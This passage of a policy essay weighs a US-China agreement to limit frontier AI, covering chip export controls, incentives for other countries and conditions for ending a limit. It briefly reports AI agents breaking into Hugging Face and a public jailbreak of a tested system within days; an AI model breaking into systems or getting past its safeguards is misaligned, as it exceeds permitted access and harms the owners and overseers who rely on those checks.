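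Other governments have mostly made speeches. At the UN General Assembly in September, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). These figures don't measure support for limits, and many of the speakers were concerned about fair access to AI.

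On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possibility that people could lose control of it. France, which called the meeting, argued that AI makes dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise easier to obtain. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

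### What each side could gain or lose

Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts the best American models about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, citing a 2026 estimate by Emberson. That lead affects which kind of limit each government should prefer.

Suppose both countries are advancing at the same speed. If the United States alone stopped for a year, China would go from seven months behind to five months ahead. If both accepted a ceiling at the level of today's best American models, China would catch up in seven months. If both slowed to half speed, the United States would stay ahead, and China would need 14 months to reach the current American level. The United States should therefore prefer a slower pace, and China should prefer a ceiling. A freeze on the number of chips in each country would suit the United States best, but China would probably reject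 it for the same reason that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan.

Trump has mostly talked about winning at AI. In September he said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). When he and Xi agreed on the incident channel, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

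China's government says it wants global rules. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control during his visit to the White House. China has given up little by supporting such rules so far, because a country that is behind loses less from a rule that binds everyone. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) notes that Beijing is also courting other countries with open-source AI. A strict limit on frontier AI would probably restrict the release of such models.

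### Chip controls as leverage and as an obstacle

The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy is the H200, and they need a licence for it. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions. The new rules also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power.

These controls could help bring about an agreement, because the United States could offer to relax them in return for inspections. They also make a slowdown less risky for American leaders, who might refuse one if China were only weeks behind. A government that knows how to deny chips to a country can also threaten to do so again if that country breaks a treaty.

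The controls also give Chinese officials reason to suspect that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back. In his September essay, Amodei asked for a slowdown but also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

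The ministry was much friendlier in December, when reporters asked about Amodei's support for a global pause that included China. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called for a global framework based on broad consensus and for measures to prevent AI "from getting out of control", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). But she did not accept a pause, and said governments must "accurately gauge the appropriate level of regulation", which could describe almost any policy. The change in tone suggests that Beijing objects less to restraint itself than to the blockade attached to it, though two press briefings are weak evidence, and agreeing in general terms does not commit China to anything.

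The leverage that the United States gets from its chip export controls may not last. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own supply chain, although he thinks its chipmakers are probably many years behind. Each year of restrictions gives Chinese companies more reason to do without American chips, and inspectors would find it harder to track chips from factories they had never monitored. If the United States wants to trade the controls for an agreement, it should probably do so while China still wants the chips.

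Dropping the export controls first would be a mistake, because China would gain computing power before it had accepted any limit. It would be safer for the United States to license more chips gradually for Chinese data centres that admit inspectors, and to stop if the inspectors lost access. Chinese officials would want something similar in return, such as inspections of American data centres, since otherwise only China would be giving up secrets.

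### Do governments agree about the harm?

Officials in the United States and China now say that humans must stay in control of AI, and the UN secretary-general has named runaway AI as one of three existential threats. But losing control can mean that people lose control of an AI system, or that a government loses control of what its citizens do with one. A cap on training could help with the first danger but would do little about the second, so two governments could both call AI dangerous and still want very different rules. Finke adds other worries that might lead governments to negotiate, such as engineered pandemics, military instability and unemployment.

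Some people think enforcement would hardly matter if governments were convinced that superintelligence could cause human extinction, because no government would want to build something that would kill its own people. Finke makes the weaker argument that governments will be more willing to accept intrusive checks and give up some sovereignty the more they fear AI. John F. Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war, and within a decade many countries had accepted nuclear inspections that would once have seemed outrageous.

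The nuclear arms race shows that shared fear of a technology does not always stop rivals from building more of it. American and Soviet leaders believed that a nuclear war could destroy both countries, yet the world's nuclear arsenal kept growing until 1986 because each side thought that more weapons would deter the other. A government could likewise believe that superintelligence is deadly and conclude that it must build a safe one before a careless rival builds a dangerous one. Even governments that shared this fear would therefore need to check that the others were keeping to any agreed limits.

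Finke assumes that governments negotiating a limit would fear AI about as much as leaders feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and cites a 2023 statement signed by many leading AI figures from the United States and China. But most signatories were researchers and executives, who cannot commit a government.

Governments may also go on disagreeing about the danger for years. Nobody can measure the chance that people will lose control of AI the way scientists measured the loss of ozone. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, one official could see proof that companies can't control their models, and another a security failure that engineers then fixed. Trump knew about that incident and several others when he rejected calls for a pause because he said it would help China. For now, the American government's behaviour fits continued disagreement better than the idea that evidence will soon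 lead governments to agree.

Chatham House, a London think tank, has argued that only a crisis will make governments act. The Cuban Missile Crisis supports this argument, since Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year of it. The response to the AI incidents of 2026 also supports it. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) reports that world leaders at the UN called for stronger safeguards after those incidents and warnings from company insiders. The United States and China agreed on their own channel the same week.

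But incidents that caused limited damage led only to a channel and a dialogue. If governments act only in proportion to the last crisis, they would agree to a pause only after a very large one, and with superintelligence the first crisis of that size might be too severe to recover from. A crisis can also speed up a race, as when the United States decided to build the hydrogen bomb after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Governments would be more likely to respond to a crisis with an agreement if they had already drafted rules and tested inspections.

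### How to bring in other countries

In Finke's scenario, China and the members of NATO sign first. That leaves out Taiwan and South Korea, whose factories make most of the world's AI chips and the fast memory those chips need. It also leaves out Japan, India and the Gulf states, some of which could pay for large data centres. The founding members could use several incentives to bring these countries in.

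The simplest offer is to let countries that accept inspections buy AI chips and use the best permitted models, much as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can get help with nuclear power. The founders would give up little, since their companies want the sales. But more countries would then have chips that somebody has to monitor. The offer is worth nothing to a country that can't afford chips or lacks the electricity to run them, and it is less attractive if anyone can download a good Chinese model for free. China would have to value the agreement more than the goodwill it gains by giving models away.

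Poorer countries might want a share of the benefits instead. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest about $730 billion this year, so a 1 per cent levy on that investment would raise $7.3 billion, more than 20 times the yearly budget of the fund that helped developing countries give up CFCs. The money could pay for computing time, training and AI tools for hospitals and schools. American taxpayers and shareholders would object to paying most of the bill, and a middle-income country that hopes to build its own frontier AI might not give that up for a modest share. If the limits reduced the companies' profits, there would also be less to share.

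Members could also tie trade to safety certification. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards, and airlines from a country that fails can't open new routes to the United States. An AI agreement could similarly certify countries instead of companies, and members could refuse to buy AI services from a country without a certificate. Governments would then have a reason to supervise their own companies. But a small country might have no one qualified to do this, so it could lose its AI exports even though none of its companies was near the frontier. Members would need to exempt such countries or pay to train their regulators. The assessors would also be under pressure to pass powerful countries and fail unpopular ones.

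Denying chips to countries outside the agreement is the harshest option. It would work like the Montreal Protocol's ban on selling CFCs to non-members, and it would be very effective if the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands all took part, because nobody else could supply comparable chips soon. If China stayed out, it could sell its own chips to the countries that members had cut off. Chip companies would lose customers, some of whom would turn to smugglers. The ban would also hurt universities and hospitals in countries that had stayed out for unrelated reasons or that members had kept out. It would have to cover rentals as well as sales, since a company with no chips can still rent them over the internet.

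These incentives work best together because countries have different reasons for refusing to join. A subsidy will not persuade a country that refuses because it distrusts the United States, and a threat to withhold chips has little effect on a country that never planned to buy any. The first members also need to control enough of the chip supply between them that exclusion would harm other countries, so bringing in Taiwan and South Korea early would probably matter more than bringing in a hundred countries that don't produce chips.

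### How a limit would loosen or end

A government is more likely to accept a limit if it knows how the limit can end. Finke distinguishes conditions for relaxing a limit, for example by raising the amount of compute that a training run may use, from conditions for ending the whole agreement. A good condition should meet four criteria, in this order of importance:

1. Accuracy: it is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to game it.
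2. Preservation of sovereignty: a country that changes its mind about AI has a plausible way out.
3. Verifiability: everyone can tell whether it has been met.
4. Precedent: earlier treaties have used something like it successfully.

The table gives Finke's grades for six options.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition; the limit stays unless all members agree to end it | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
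| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed end date for the limit is easy to check but unrelated to safety, and companies could use the wait to prepare to race. If the limit instead ended after a period without incidents, a country that wanted it to continue could cause incidents on purpose, and a few quiet years with weak models would not prove that stronger ones were safe. Progress in safety is the most relevant condition, but nobody has a reliable test for it. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours. None of them got it to answer all ten forbidden questions, but several people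 did within five days of the developer opening the test to the public.

Finke's solution is to postpone the decision. The limit would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the limit for two years or end the agreement.

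The idea comes from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments promised to study the ozone layer before they had agreed on any cuts. Because AI moves much faster, Finke would impose the limit first and study how to lift it afterwards. But if an extension needs everyone's consent, a single member could end the limit by refusing every proposal. Finke mentions that a chosen group of members could decide instead.

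A fixed cap on compute would also weaken during those five years as algorithms improved. Finke accepts this, but if the compute needed for a given ability fell tenfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take only 10^21 five years later. By then, the cap might restrict so little that relaxing it would make little difference.

Any member could also leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events made staying too dangerous. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction started could leave by the time the outsider was ready to train. If members had to give a year's notice, the outsider could be months ahead before any of them was free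 to respond.

Four months' notice is fairly short. In a study of 86 international agreements that Finke cites, 28 per cent required four months or less. The Paris Agreement requires a year, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two, after which the treaty ended for all its members. Short notice makes an agreement easier to join but also easier to abandon. The United States left the treaty that limited missile defences in 2002, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following year, although many members do not recognise its withdrawal. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no one outside the agreement had a real chance of building frontier AI.

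The calculation suits a cap near today's frontier, where breaking the limit takes a huge data centre. Under MIRI's much lower cap, an outsider could break the limit with a thousand chips, which it might install in weeks. But it would still be far behind the leading countries, so members would have less reason to leave. The notice period also assumes that members cannot detect the outsider's chips in advance. If they were counting the world's chips, they would be warned earlier and could agree to a longer notice period.

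### The case against seeking an agreement

Opponents can argue that a limit would restrain only the countries that honour it. American companies face employees who talk to journalists, shareholders who sue and courts that enforce the law. China's government could hide a project at a military site, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons, and research on algorithms leaves little for inspectors to find. If the United States paused for two years while China continued at full speed, China would go from seven months behind to 17 months ahead. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. On this view, an agreement would be worse than none because it would weaken the country most likely to obey it and make everyone else feel safe.

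Negotiations could do harm even if they failed. The United States might relax its chip controls in return for promises, or delay rules for its own companies while waiting for China. Kratsios's objection to global governance also has some merit, since an organisation that decides who may train advanced AI would be very powerful, and whoever controlled it could abuse that power.

A secret project would have fewer chips and researchers than an open one, and it would have to avoid anything that a satellite or defector might reveal. The argument about cheating nevertheless assumes that both would advance equally fast. If the secret project advanced at a third of the normal speed, China would make eight months of progress in two years of cheating and end up one month ahead. That would still worry American officials, but it is a much smaller risk, and they could reduce it further by staying ready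 to resume development quickly.

Supporters of an agreement also doubt that an American lead is a safe alternative. A seven-month lead leaves little time to make superintelligence safe, and spies could shorten it. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it makes no difference which country builds the first one. This reply depends on how likely such a loss of control is, so people who think the danger is small will reasonably prefer the lead.

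The objections to signing a strict treaty next year are much stronger than the objections to the preparation it would require. The United States could agree with China on which incidents should be reported, test inspections at a data centre and draft an exit clause without relaxing chip controls or slowing any company.
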